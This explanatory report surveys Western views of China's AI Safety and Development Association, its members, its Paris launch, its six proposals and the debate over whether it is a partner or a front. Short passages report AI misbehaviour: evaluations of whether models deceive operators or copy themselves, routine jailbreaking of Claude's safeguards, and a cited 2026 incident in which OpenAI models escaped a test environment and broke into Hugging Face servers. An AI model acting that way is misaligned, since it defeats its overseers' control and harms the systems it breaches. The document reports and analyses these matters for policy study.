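# How Western researchers and analysts received the China AI Safety and Development Association

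## What the association is and how it came to be launched in Paris

The China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA, is a network of eight Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks. Its organisers presented it in Paris on 11 February 2025, alongside an international AI summit. They described it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that the United Kingdom, the United States and other governments had been setting up since late 2023. The eight members kept their own staff, money and work, and gained a common name to use abroad.

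Western safety researchers and policy analysts disagree about the China AI Safety and Development Association. Some see a partner for technical talks on the most serious risks from AI, some see a diplomatic front, and many see something in between. The public record is thin, and much of it comes from a few Western authors or the association's own hosts, so the source of each claim matters a good deal.

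### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government-backed body that studies, tests or helps reduce risks from AI. Some institutes deal mostly with harms that are already visible, such as privacy violations, biased systems and AI-generated abuse images, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment. Others put catastrophic risk first, meaning very large-scale harm, such as an AI-assisted attack on critical infrastructure or an advanced system that people can no longer control. Analysts often call these "frontier" risks because they expect them from the most capable models of the day.

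Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the British institute three jobs: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic research on AI safety, and passing information between governments, companies, researchers and the public. Its evaluations would cover whether a model helps people do harm, for example in cybercrime or in chemistry and biology; how it affects society, including through bias or manipulation; whether its safeguards withstand attacks; and whether it has abilities that could let it escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself. The institute was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe, and took no responsibility for decisions to release one.

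The American institute was part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and its planned work focused more on standards. According to the news site MeriTalk, it was to develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models and for watermarking AI-generated content, and to provide test environments where researchers could examine new risks.

A year later the two institutes shared early results from a fairly typical test. They had examined an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the American company Anthropic, before its release. According to TIME, they measured its biological, cyber and software capabilities and tried to break the safeguards meant to make it refuse harmful requests. Both institutes found that people could routinely get around those safeguards.

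The European Union's AI Office works differently. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the institutes and their equivalents across nine possible functions, from research and testing to forming consortia of experts, and only the AI Office has the job of investigating breaches of domestic rules. The office does almost no research. Yet Elmgren and Guest observed in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* (November 2024) that it counts as an institute in practice because it represents the EU when the institutes meet. So there was already a precedent for a body that belonged to the group mainly because it represented its jurisdiction at meetings. The precedent is limited, since the AI Office also has regulatory functions at home.

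### A network of ten, without China

At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, a group of governments signed a statement of intent to link their institutes. The resulting International Network of AI Safety Institutes met for the first time in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Its ten initial members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which served as its first chair.

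American, British and Singaporean experts had already led a joint test of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, according to NIST's fact sheet on the Network's launch (2024). They checked its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to invent content. They found that small differences in how each team ran a test could change the result, so two governments need to agree how to test a model before they can compare their findings. A government outside the Network has no formal say in that agreement.

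China was not part of it. This was a little odd, because Chinese officials had attended earlier meetings. A vice minister of science and technology led the delegation to Bletchley Park, where China signed the closing declaration alongside the United States and the EU. Chinese representatives also went to Seoul, though they did not sign the statement on the network. The Chinese government had no seat in San Francisco, though some individual Chinese experts joined some of the sessions, according to Meinhardt and Webster's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025), an article from DigiChina, Stanford University's project on Chinese technology policy.

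Observers offered three explanations, mostly in private. One was bureaucratic delay, because China had no precedent for this kind of body and had several candidates to run it. Beijing and Shanghai had each founded a local institute, and Elmgren and Guest thought both were seeking promotion to national status. The Beijing institute shortened its name to "Beijing-AISI" and hosted the British institute for a meeting in October 2024.

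Another explanation was that China had been excluded. Elmgren and Guest state that it received no invitation to San Francisco. Gina Raimondo, then the US Commerce Secretary, had told the Associated Press that officials were still working out who else might come "in terms of scientists" (ABC News, *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco after election*). Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, sent the meeting a recorded message about not letting the Chinese Communist Party "write the rules of the road". Before the meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) had suggested making China an associate member, or admitting particular Chinese scientists and institutions as observers, so that the United States and its allies would not have to choose between full membership and none. According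 to Geopolitechs, a newsletter whose author attended several of the side events in Paris, members of the Chinese delegation there took the harsher view that Washington had used the Network to settle testing standards within the West and leave China out of them.

The last explanation was that Chinese officials feared rejection. It would be embarrassing to found an institute on a Western model in order to join a Western-led group and then be refused, so if they expected to be refused, they had less reason to found one.

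None of these explanations was ever confirmed, but some evidence suggests that delay was not the only reason. Kenya and Australia also had no institute in November 2024, yet both received invitations, and Kenya had not signed the Seoul statement. The hosts could evidently overlook such gaps when they wanted to. Meinhardt and Webster still judged that the lack of a Chinese institute was at least partly what kept China out. The explanations may well have reinforced one another, since expecting a refusal would have given a slow bureaucracy a good excuse.

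### From rival bids to a network

Public discussion of a Chinese institute began some months before the San Francisco meeting. In June 2024, at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory, several Chinese panellists spoke favourably of the idea in reply to Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who campaigns on AI risk. In July a plenary meeting of the Communist Party's leadership set the goal of a system for supervising AI safety, but did not specify which risks it meant. Confusion followed, as different groups seemed to be bidding for the role and websites appeared claiming to belong to a Chinese AISI. In September Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, showed a slide at the United Nations with the name "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". Singer and colleagues reconstruct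 this sequence from dozens of interviews, but do not say who chose among the bidders, or whether anyone did.

The association's form as a network suggests that nobody had to choose a single institution. Elmgren and Guest had guessed in November that China might form a consortium from existing bodies, and by early 2025 Canada, France and India had all set up their own institutes that way. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, gave an official-sounding reason for the network in Paris on 10 February 2025, the day before the launch. When asked at a Tony Blair Institute forum why China had no AI safety institute, she replied that it now had an equivalent, set up with government support. She said that many departments, institutions and companies in China worked on AI safety, and a network would let all of them take part. *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance at the Paris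 AI Summit* (2025) records her answer and was published by the Center for International Security and Strategy, which she leads at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Singer and colleagues gave a less flattering reason, that a network spares the government from picking a winner, though both accounts can be true.

### The launch and the people behind it

The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance organised the launch as an official side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. The Tsinghua institute's own report, *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), counts more than 60 experts, over 150 registrations on site and an online audience above 140,000. The guest list shows Western interest, with people from the Carnegie Endowment, the Brookings Institution and the Frontier Model Forum, among others, and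 Tegmark as one of the speakers.

The sources disagree even on the subject of the day. Singer and colleagues give the title as "Promoting International Cooperation on AI Safety and Inclusive Development". The hosts' report gives the theme as "Progress in AI Technology and Its Application", which doesn't mention safety.

The eight members fall into three groups, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety, sets out:

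- Universities and research institutes: Tsinghua University, Peking University, and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.
- State-backed laboratories: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (Shanghai AI Lab), and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.
- Think tanks under the industry ministry: CAICT, short for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, and CCID, the China Center for Information Industry Development.

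Most of these names were already familiar to people who followed the subject. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, an October 2024 survey by Elmgren and Guest for the US think tank IAPS, had identified five Chinese bodies as the most promising counterparts for foreign institutes. Four of them were in the association, counting the Institute for AI International Governance as part of Tsinghua. The association did not include the fifth, TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, or the local institutes in Beijing and Shanghai that had seemed to be competing for the national role.

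CCID's membership puzzled Singer and colleagues. It had played little part in international AI policy, and its work includes coordinating more than twenty organisations, including the national semiconductor association, and providing testing services for the military industry. They guess that CCID may supply administrative support, as it does for industry associations, or may represent industrial development in a group otherwise weighted towards safety.

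Four people matter most in the story:

- Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in the field, and has warned bluntly about severe risks from AI.
- Xue Lan, the dean of the Institute for AI International Governance, advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and chaired the launch.
- Fu Ying, the former diplomat, became the association's most visible advocate, although its website did not mention her.
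- Zeng Yi, who works on brain-inspired AI and on AI ethics, directs Beijing-AISI and signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war.

At the launch, Xue described the association as China's equivalent of an AISI and said it would represent the Chinese side in dialogue and collaboration with institutes elsewhere. He did not claim that it would test models.

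### The six-point initiative

The organisers also shared a document with six proposals for international cooperation. In short:

1. Build a global framework with the United Nations as the central place for consultation and with safety institutes sharing good practice, so that governments know about the most advanced systems and can curb dangerous ones.
2. Work together against misuse, including disinformation and the use of AI by terrorists and organised crime.
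3. Agree scientifically on risks and "red lines", meaning limits that no developer should cross, and set early warning thresholds for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks to humans.
4. Share information on safety standards, regulation and research among scientists, companies and governments.
5. Set up international research networks on AI security, and expert panels to identify and assess risks.
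6. Help countries with less AI capacity to build their own, with infrastructure, training platforms and facilities for safety testing.

The third proposal would stand out to safety researchers. In their field, a threshold is a level of capability or risk, set in advance, at which a developer or government has to act. Companies that signed voluntary commitments at the Seoul summit had promised to define such thresholds for themselves. Now a group of state-linked Chinese institutions was recommending them for the whole world, in a text that named existential risk.

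The Chinese version is slightly weaker on this point. It refers to giving early warning about such systems but has no word for "thresholds", and one can issue a warning without setting a level beforehand. This difference doesn't support a strong conclusion, because the English version is weaker elsewhere. In the fifth proposal, the expert panel would handle "testing and assessment" in Chinese but only "assessment" in English. In both languages, the six points contain no capability level, deadline or duty for the eight members themselves.

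### Three puzzles in the name

The Chinese name translates literally as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", while the English name puts "safety" before "development". Singer and colleagues think this may be deliberate, to emphasize safety to foreign audiences and development to domestic ones. Their suspicion is reasonable, but the hosts' own English report of the launch has "Development and Safety" in its headline and "Safety and Development" near its end, which looks more like haste than careful messaging.

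"Association" is also a loose translation. The Chinese word, *wangluo*, means "network", and Fu used "Network" in English both in Paris and in her newspaper article on the launch. According to Silicon UK's *International Tensions Surface At Paris AI Summit*, she said that the name was meant to stress collaboration. Singer and colleagues suggest that "association" may have been chosen to avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which China had not joined. They thought the English name might still change, but the association was organising events as CnAISDA in July 2026, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026).

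The word for "safety", *anquan*, causes more confusion because it also means "security" and appears in the Chinese terms for national security and cybersecurity. At the summits and among the institutes, it clearly means AI safety. Inside China it keeps both senses, and it carries political weight because Xi Jinping has made the balance between development and security one of his central themes. Meinhardt and Webster note that CAICT published a framework for AI *anquan* in 2018, before the present international field of AI safety had taken shape. A Chinese official and a British evaluator can therefore use the agreed translation and still have different problems in mind.

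### The first Western reading

Meinhardt and Webster published on 6 February 2025, five days before the launch. The association's website was only in English and had many broken links, and they found only a few references to the association on Chinese social media. From these sources they identified its eight members and a contact point at Tsinghua, and learned that it claimed to represent China in dialogue with foreign institutes. They also found an official list of summit events that called it "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute". They concluded that it was in effect a consortium of existing institutions. They saw no clear sign that it was a government office, though some members are under ministries and all answer to the state to some degree.

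The association's website named ten experts without giving their roles. Meinhardt and Webster could not tell who led the association, if anyone did, whether it would have a secretariat, or how it would affect the members' own work. They read its creation chiefly as a sign that China still wanted to be included in international discussions on AI safety. They thought it might make it easier for China to join the International Network, but they expected opposition to Chinese participation to persist, especially after the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models had heightened the sense of competition.

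The launch clarified less than Western analysts had hoped. The hosts' report names no director, and Geopolitechs, whose writer was in Paris, described a loose network with no secretariat or executive body. In its review of the first three months of 2025, Concordia AI still listed the association's domestic mandate, its relationship with the government and its capacity to test models as open questions.

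## The case that it is a real partner, led by people worried about catastrophic risk

In the most favourable Western reading, the people behind the association matter more than its limited public presence. Several of them had warned about catastrophic risk from AI years before the Paris launch, and they persuaded the Chinese state to support a body with that risk on its agenda. Foreign researchers with the same worry would then have sincere counterparts to talk to in China.

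The fullest version of this argument is the Carnegie paper by Singer and colleagues, published in June 2025, four months after the launch. It draws on dozens of interviews and a survey of hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Communist Party documents. This method suits a body that has published so little about itself, but the main text does not tie particular claims to particular interviews, so a reader can't tell how much of the account depends on the founders' own statements.

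### From scientists' worry to a public body

In the paper's account, a small group of Chinese scientists started to worry about catastrophic risk in the late 2010s. Their concern appeared in an official text in 2021, when the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms for AI that included keeping it under human control at all times. Xue Lan chaired the advisory body that issued them. But regulators at the time seemed mainly interested in "content security", meaning that AI should not produce or spread material the Party considered harmful.

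By 2023, Chinese scientists had also produced a body of technical work. They had published surveys of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. They had built tests such as SALAD-Bench, which checks whether language models will help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or psychological manipulation.

In May 2023, other prominent Chinese academics and business leaders joined Zeng Yi in signing the statement on extinction risk. In October, Chinese and Western scientists issued a joint letter in Oxford calling for coordinated global action to prevent uncontrolled frontier AI development. The Carnegie paper treats the Bletchley Park summit a few weeks later as the turning point, because once Britain and the United States had AI safety institutes, some Chinese experts wanted a counterpart at home.

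Singer and colleagues call these people "policy entrepreneurs", meaning people who push an idea into policy by choosing the right time and presenting it in terms that suit those in power. Their chance came in July 2024, when the Party set a goal of creating a system for supervising AI safety. The official explanation of that goal referred to jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations". But a later article in the *People's Daily*, by a senior official from Jiangsu province, called for research on "frontier safety technology", and some observers took these events as a sign that the top leadership might care about frontier risks. The group formed its association seven months after the Party set the goal.

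France and India announced their own institutes in January 2025, and neither mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control. A month later, the Chinese association put existential risk in its founding text. Singer and colleagues conclude that the association returned to the concern behind the first institutes just as newer ones were moving away from it. If Beijing had wanted only to join international discussions, it could have followed France's example. This inference isn't conclusive, because the British and American institutes were the most important ones to impress, and both had worked on catastrophic risk.

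### How far the founders' concern goes

The founders' statements are the strongest part of the case. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Andrew Yao compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than humans and said, "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." He also helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists have issued joint warnings about existential risk. Yao and Xue co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Zeng has raised the risk of extinction at the UN Security Council.

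All of this came before the association existed, and much of it is blunter than diplomacy requires. It is good evidence that these three people are sincere, but much weaker evidence about the other experts on the association's website or the eight institutions.

The founders also disagree with Western safety researchers on some points. In her newspaper article on the launch, Fu Ying defended open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. She accepted that they may be easier to misuse but argued that their openness helps people find problems. She was answering Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report and has warned that releasing very capable models this way could be catastrophic. Many leading open-source developers are Chinese, so her position also suits Chinese industry.

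An article on the website of CISS, the Tsinghua centre that Fu leads, is more critical of the language of AI safety. It describes the assessment of AI risk as "strategic gamesmanship" and argues that American talk of existential risk makes US technology companies look like both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. It also treats China's slogan that AI safety is "a global public good" as a narrative that challenges Western dominance. Xue led the drafting of a 2024 paper based on the public-good idea. People close to the association can evidently believe in a safety argument and also see its strategic uses.

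### Ideas that spread without a treaty

In the Carnegie paper, Singer and colleagues also think the association shows how rival states can reduce shared risks without the treaty that many people who worry about AI assume they will need. In their account, scientists pick up an idea abroad, bring it home and connect it to something their government already wants, and existing institutions then adopt it in a local form. No government has to make a concession to a rival. Singer and colleagues advise foreigners to spend less effort on formal structures and more on helping shared technical concerns enter Chinese policy.

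Their main example is the voluntary commitments on risk thresholds that AI developers made at the Seoul summit. One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, signed at the time, and two more, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed later. In December 2024 China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the industry ministry, published similar commitments with 17 Chinese signatories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, which had not signed the Seoul commitments.

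The Chinese commitments are a real example of an idea crossing a border, but it is hard to credit the association for them because they came out two months before its Paris launch. People at its member institutions may well deserve some credit, since CAICT is closely tied to the alliance.

Copying commitments also does not ensure that companies keep them. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) were more cautious when they returned to the subject in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, eight months after the launch. The association had reissued the commitments under its own name in July 2025, with slightly more on frontier risks and international cooperation, but DeepSeek was missing from the second round. None of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, although compliance elsewhere was patchy too. The paper still describes "organic diffusion of best practices"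 and cites Shanghai AI Lab, which had used the British institute's software in its tests.

The harder problem for the thesis is that it works best when safety also serves the national interest. A Chinese ministry has its own reasons to want models that don't help terrorists, but much less reason to delay a valuable model because it might harm a rival, or even everyone. People who want a treaty usually want it for those latter cases, and the company promises can't show whether ideas alone would be enough there.

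Carnegie researchers have kept developing the approach. Singer's colleague Matt Sheehan proposed "AI safety in parallel", which he described as modest and pragmatic, in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). Singer, the Carnegie paper's lead author, recommended a series of small agreements and limited technical exchanges in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain* (2026). He also conceded that the two countries could not yet agree on what AI's most serious risks are.

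### Evidence for advocates of an agreement

Others cite the association to support the kind of formal agreement that the Carnegie authors think may be unnecessary. They are answering an argument that the journalist Derek Thompson often hears and sets out in *How China Thinks About AI* (2026): America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't do so unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has good reason to look for signs that China might cooperate.

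The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, lists statements by Chinese leaders, diplomats and scientists in a three-page memo, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The memo gives the association its own entry, describing it as "China's own AI safety institute". It quotes the association's website on the importance of AI governance to "the future of humanity" and, citing the Carnegie paper, names Yao, Xue and Zeng among the association's leaders. It also quotes Yao's warning from June 2025 that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people."

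The memo gives the wrong founding date for the association, June 2025. The launch report from the Institute for AI International Governance shows that the correct month is February. The Carnegie paper came out in June, so someone may have confused the two dates. The error hardly affects the argument, though it suggests that these advocates knew the association mostly through one Western paper.

The memo is decent evidence that China would join talks, but weak evidence about what it would accept in them. It gathers favourable statements and leaves out unfavourable ones, which is normal for advocacy. Most of the official statements call for discussion, a framework or a larger role for the United Nations, and none offers to slow Chinese development or let foreigners inspect it. The clearest restraint on the list is Xi Jinping's agreement with President Joe Biden in November 2024 that AI should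 not control nuclear weapons, and that agreement predates the association.

Other Western figures have been encouraging on narrower grounds. Max Tegmark spoke at the Paris launch, though that did not amount to endorsing its host. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, praised research by one member of the association, Shanghai AI Lab. He said it showed Chinese and Western risk evaluations growing closer, according to AI Frontiers, the magazine that published the Carnegie authors' follow-up.

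### Influence over China's leaders

A sincere partner is much more useful if the government listens to it. Singer and colleagues suggest that the group "may be influencing" the leadership. Their main evidence is an April 2025 study session held by the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group of about two dozen people. It was only the group's second such session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Two months earlier, the association had asked for early warning about dangerous AI systems.

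The paper proposed testing this idea by whether top leaders engaged seriously with frontier safety at the World AI Conference in July 2025, and whether concrete commitments followed. The result was fairly disappointing. The association hosted well-attended panels and reissued the company commitments, but Premier Li Qiang used his speech to back a new World AI Cooperation Organization, and China's diplomacy was turning towards spreading the use of AI. In AI Frontiers that October, the same authors judged that frontier safety was still secondary to economic growth and that the association had taken "little substantive action" on global risks.

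A year later the language became much stronger. In his speech to the July 2026 conference, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He repeated, almost word for word, the Politburo summary's call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He praised the World AI Cooperation Organization at some length but did not mention the association.

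Western specialists disagreed about what the speech meant. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called it Xi's first known reference to loss of control specifically from AI, though he had raised the idea in January when discussing future technologies in general. She doubted that Chinese leaders share the international safety community's worries about alignment. "Control" can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, and an essay in the Party's main theory journal the day before had stressed human judgement and power more broadly. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China still expected practical results, most likely more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese developers may publish.

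In November 2026, the same journal, *Qiushi*, went further by publishing Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance", 2026). The essay said that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also said that in an "intelligence explosion", usually understood as a rapid process in which AI improves itself, systems might develop goals that humans did not expect and could even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the passage eleven days later in Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026). According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post by jacquesthibs (2026) on the forum LessWrong, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post also notes that some may read the essay as the journal's own view, and that the essay does not call for slowing down.

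The warning is one sentence in a long essay, and it comes after deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. As a remedy, Qing Yuan advises starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. The essay presents Xi's July speech as its guide and names the United Nations and the World AI Cooperation Organization as the forums that matter, but, like Xi, it leaves out the association.

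Chinese leaders and Party writers now use some of the founders' language, but that doesn't show that they got it from the founders, let alone from the association.

Some of the language is older than the association. The demand for human control was already in the 2021 norms from the body Xue chaired. If he helped put it into official use, he did so four years before Paris, through a government advisory role he already had. That would be real influence, but a foreign institute hoping to reach Chinese leaders through the association would learn little from it.

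Party writers also have other sources. A July 2026 commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?") (Zhong Yan 2026), starts from an incident that month in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It also cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Elon Musk, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said in Shanghai in 2025 that the chance of AI escaping control entirely was 10 to 20 percent. It mentions none of the association's leaders. The incident can't fully explain the Party's concern, since Xi had already spoken of loss of control in January, but the commentary shows that a Party writer could reach the same conclusion from American news and Western experts.

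Another possible explanation is China's progress in AI. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argued in the DigiChina forum that Chinese decision-makers saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while China's models lagged behind. As the models approached the frontier, Beijing gained a reason to show foreign audiences that it shared their worries. Lu left open whether the change was strategic or opportunistic. On this account, the leaders and the association sound alike because both want to be credible abroad.

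Xi can also influence Xue. In an interview published by the newsletter Pekingnology, Xue was asked to explain the thinking behind Xi's approach to AI governance. An adviser in his position explains the leadership's views to the public as well as offering his own, so a phrase that both men use could have come from either.

The founders clearly have access. In January 2026 the *People's Daily* printed *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence") (Peng and Zeng, 2026), a conversation between Zeng and one of the newspaper's commentators. It introduced Zeng as a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the head of Beijing-AISI, but did not mention the association.

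Other powerful officials seem unmoved. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on the dangers of AI. Thorbecke (2026) pointed out in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* that the essay did not mention human extinction. Chen's first concern was that deepfakes and influence operations could damage social stability, and his second was cyber threats. That month Beijing also rejected a wave of American warnings as "fearmongering". According to Thorbecke (2026) in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Beijing saw the calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back.

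Shared phrases about control and early warning are too common, and have too many possible origins, to show that the association influenced policy. Better evidence would be a record of its members briefing the Politburo, or a Chinese regulation that adopted something distinctive from the Paris proposals, such as warning thresholds for systems that pose existential risks.

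## The case that it is mainly a diplomatic front

A sceptic can accept that Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi mean what they say about catastrophic risk and still doubt the body they helped to found. The usual shorthand for that doubt is that the association is a diplomatic front, but "front" can stand for three quite different claims:

- The association exists to represent China abroad.
- It has too little substance to be anyone's partner.
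- Its purpose is to mislead foreigners or to gain an advantage over them.

People can hold one of these views without holding the others. Representing a country doesn't make an organization fraudulent, any more than it does an embassy. And an organization with too few resources to be a partner would probably also be bad at deceiving people.

### Representing China abroad

The association's organisers make this claim themselves, both on the early website that DigiChina examined and at the Paris launch. Singer and colleagues agree that this is its primary function. In the executive summary of their paper, they write that the government's backing "likely stems primarily from aspirations for global participation". Later in the paper they are more cautious, writing that the Party's support "may stem in large part" from those aspirations rather than from deep concern about AI safety.

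Analysts who hold this view seem to infer the motive mainly from the association's design and the leadership's other priorities. The association gave foreign institutes a single point of contact, but it put no binding requirements on Chinese developers that might make them less competitive. It showed few signs of taking on domestic work, and the leadership's immediate priority at home was economic growth from AI. A government worried mainly about its own country's models would probably have started with a body that could test them.

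That inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Alex Colville explains in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) that companies must already satisfy the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, to launch a model legally in China. The association may therefore lack such powers only because Beijing has given them to another body. A government can also want a place in the talks partly because it is worried about the subject.

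Beijing certainly wanted to be present at the Paris summit. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing led the Chinese delegation as Xi Jinping's special envoy, which Concordia AI considered a significant step up from the vice minister who went to Bletchley Park. But the association also took China into an unfamiliar setting. Singer and colleagues point out that Chinese diplomats usually prefer to discuss AI at the United Nations. Approaching the safety institutes also carried some risk of a snub.

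Singer and colleagues don't treat the government's motive as damning. They write that the association is "a passport to important conversations" for the Party leadership and, for its founders, a platform that gives legitimacy to an "authentic concern". They also call it a "unified front" for China's international engagement, meaning that eight institutions can speak with one voice, though out of context the phrase could easily be taken for an accusation.

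### Too little behind the name

Geopolitechs gave the bluntest early assessment, writing after the Paris summit that the association was "not even a concrete organization". It questioned the association's significance if it merely listed China's top AI institutions under one name, without a clear agenda, authority or resources. Geopolitechs expected the association to represent China in talks with foreign institutes but thought it unlikely to test models soon, because testing would depend on China's complicated AI regulation.

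This view comes from Patrick Zhang and is not a Western one. In *About Geotechnopolitics*, he says he worked for China's Foreign Ministry for 11 years and led its international negotiations on rules for cyberspace until 2021. He is now an analyst at a global technology company and a fellow at several Chinese think tanks. He writes in a personal capacity, but his background gives him little obvious reason to belittle a Chinese diplomatic initiative, which makes his doubts more persuasive.

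His explanation also suggests that the association was not a calculated front. He thought its loose structure might reflect a lack of unified leadership on AI safety among Chinese research institutions. He also thought the government either had not fully decided on its approach or preferred to leave things as they were.

Singer, Elmgren and Guest reached a similar verdict in AI Frontiers in October 2025, though with more sympathy. After the Party called in July 2024 for a system to supervise AI safety, many observers expected an institute that would test frontier models. The three wrote that China had so far created "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system". It had no dedicated staff or budget and was not yet ready to do significant research, evaluation or policy work of its own. Their complaint about the lack of substantive action applied to the whole Chinese AI safety field,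 not only the association.

Most of the activity that analysts could point to was talk. At the World AI Conference in July 2025, the association held panels with titles such as "The Harmonious Future of AI and Humanity". Speakers discussed some serious subjects, including technical verification (ways of checking that others are keeping an agreement) and the risks that AI agents pose to whole systems. Singer, Elmgren and Guest conceded that these were "only words", but thought many people in the audience were hearing the ideas for the first time. That is useful if the aim is to spread ideas in China, but much less useful to a foreign institute looking for a partner to run a test with.

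Eight months is a short time to judge an institution, though the British and American institutes had tested a model together within about a year of their announcement. Paul Triolo, a technology specialist at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, offered a more generous view in the summer of 2026, after attending that year's conference. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), he suggests that foreigners who kept asking where China's AI safety institute was may have been asking the wrong question.

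In Triolo's account, the Chinese government spreads AI safety work across laboratories, governance institutes, standards bodies and evaluators, as it does with work in semiconductors and biotechnology. Organisations in Shanghai build much of the infrastructure for testing frontier models, while those in Beijing work out which risks to test for and why. He calls the association's launch an important milestone and thinks the wider network could become an important counterpart for foreign institutes.

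His argument is a stronger defense of the Chinese safety field than of the association. Several of the bodies he discusses are members, but others, such as Beijing-AISI and the standards committee TC260, are not, and he doesn't credit the association with dividing the work among them. He also thinks China still has to combine these strengths into a trusted national capability for independent evaluation. The association would be an obvious candidate for that job, but nothing in his account suggests that it has started. This roughly matches Singer and colleagues' June 2025 prediction that the association's real impact would come through the added influence of its member institutions and experts. It is therefore fair to call the association thin, but the same isn't necessarily true of the eight bodies behind it.

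### The charge of bad faith

The most serious claim, that the association misleads others or seeks an unfair advantage, has the least direct support. No prominent critic at a Western think tank or in a Western legislature appears to have accused the association of this by name. The critics have instead focused on two of its leaders, the safety promises of Chinese companies and Beijing's AI diplomacy in general.

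Xue and Zeng came under attack in April 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders included them in a Capitol Hill panel on the existential threat from AI. According to Fox News, Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute, said he respected Sanders's concerns about AI but thought them overstated. He opposed a decision to "partner with foreign adversaries" in discussing them. Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman from North Carolina, complained that Sanders wanted to give China a seat at the table just after Beijing had blocked Meta's purchase of the AI start-up Manus.

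Senator Dave McCormick, in an interview with Fox, called the idea "crazy" given China's record of espionage and intellectual property theft. Joe Grogan, a former adviser to President Trump, wrote in Townhall's *Sanders Invites China’s AI Czars to Washington* (2026) that the two men's presence legitimised "China's AI playbook". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and venture capitalist Marc Andreessen were also critical, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, leading scientists from the two countries could sit down together too.

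These objections were mostly about the Chinese state, its universities and its record, rather than anything Xue or Zeng had said about AI risk. Fox News referred to the association most directly, as a "CCP-backed national AI safety body" that Xue had helped to establish, but did not name it.

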